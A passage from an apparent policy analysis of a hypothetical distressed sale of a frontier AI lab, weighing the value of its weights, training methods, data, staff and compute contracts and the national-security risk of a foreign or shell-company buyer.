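The lab's training methods should stay valuable longer than its weights. They include the results of failed and successful experiments, and a rival can use both to train its next model. The methods also lose value over time, but a year's lead in them would still save a buyer around two thirds of its training computation. A national security agreement that kept the weights in Texas but let the fund's engineers read the training code would arguably protect the wrong asset, since the weights should lose their value sooner.

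Some of the data also keeps its value, because human ratings of answers, unpublished test problems and records of how customers use a model can all help train later models. However, the buyer's right to this data is less secure than its right to the weights.

The staff would probably be worth more than either. Disney expected to pay Character.AI's departing employees nine times what it paid the estate for a licence to the technology. The cloud company in this example might hire most of the researchers a month before the petition, then offer $1 billion instead of $5 billion for what was left. The Gulf fund could then win with a much lower bid, about $2.3 billion if the chance of clearance were 70%, the fallback were $0.5 billion and losses were unchanged. It would get the weights, the code and whatever the remaining staff could explain, but most of the know-how would stay in the United States.

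Computing contracts are harder to value. A buyer generally has to pay off any arrears on the contracts it takes over. A contract at an old price could be worth more than the model if chips are scarce, but if computing has become cheaper, the buyer will leave the contract behind and rent elsewhere. In this example the contract is with the cloud company, so the fund might outbid the cloud company and then depend on it to keep the model running.

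### How worrying a foreign sale would be

The main argument for treating such a sale as a serious security risk is that it would be hard to recover every copy of the weights. Wu's concerns about bankruptcies among defence contractors and the Senate Banking Democrats' concerns about Gulf investors with Chinese connections also support treating it as one. However, there is no public record of the Gulf funds seeking a lab's weights.

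Others could reply that the danger is small because American companies would reach a deal first, as they did with Inflection, Adept and Character.AI. In the example, a foreign bidder has to pay 17% to 30% more than a domestic one, and most buyers would give up at that price.

That reply relies on evidence from a boom. A frontier lab is most likely to fail in a slump, when the cloud companies' own shares are falling and their shareholders are asking why they spent so much on AI. There are already some signs of strain. The Nasdaq fell more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's listing, according to WGCU, and TechCentral.ie reports that doubts about returns on AI have hurt Nvidia, Meta and Google too. If a slump cut the domestic bid to $2 billion and the fallback to $1.5 billion, the fund would need only about $3.3 billion at a 70% chance of clearance, about a third of what MGX plans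 to invest each year.

The Trump administration wants faster reviews for investors that keep their distance from China, so it evidently thinks Gulf investment can be acceptable on that condition. Dario Amodei also came to accept Gulf money for Anthropic, but only from passive investors. His position supports selling a Gulf fund a small stake, not a whole lab with its weights and research staff.

Conditions like those in the Global Crossing agreement could still make full ownership tolerable, but they would have to cover the training code and the engineers as well as the weights, and somebody would have to enforce them for years. Outsiders would have reason to doubt that the conditions would be strictly enforced against a fund like MGX, because its chair has business ties to the president's family.

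Epoch AI's figures and the British merger regulator's reasoning in the Inflection case support the view that ageing weights matter little. This is a strong argument against paying $6.5 billion for the weights. It is a weaker argument for letting anyone have them, because the lag is longer for cyber tasks and because the estate might also hold a newer, unreleased model, which could be months ahead of everything in the published comparisons.

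The shell company's bid is probably more dangerous than the declared Gulf bid. The shell company could have the weights on day 80, when they would still be well ahead of the open models, without any promise about where they go next. The Gulf bid gives CFIUS time to object or set conditions, and the weights would lose much of their commercial value during the review. If the officials who police such a sale have only a few people to spare, they should assign them to the shell company's bid first.
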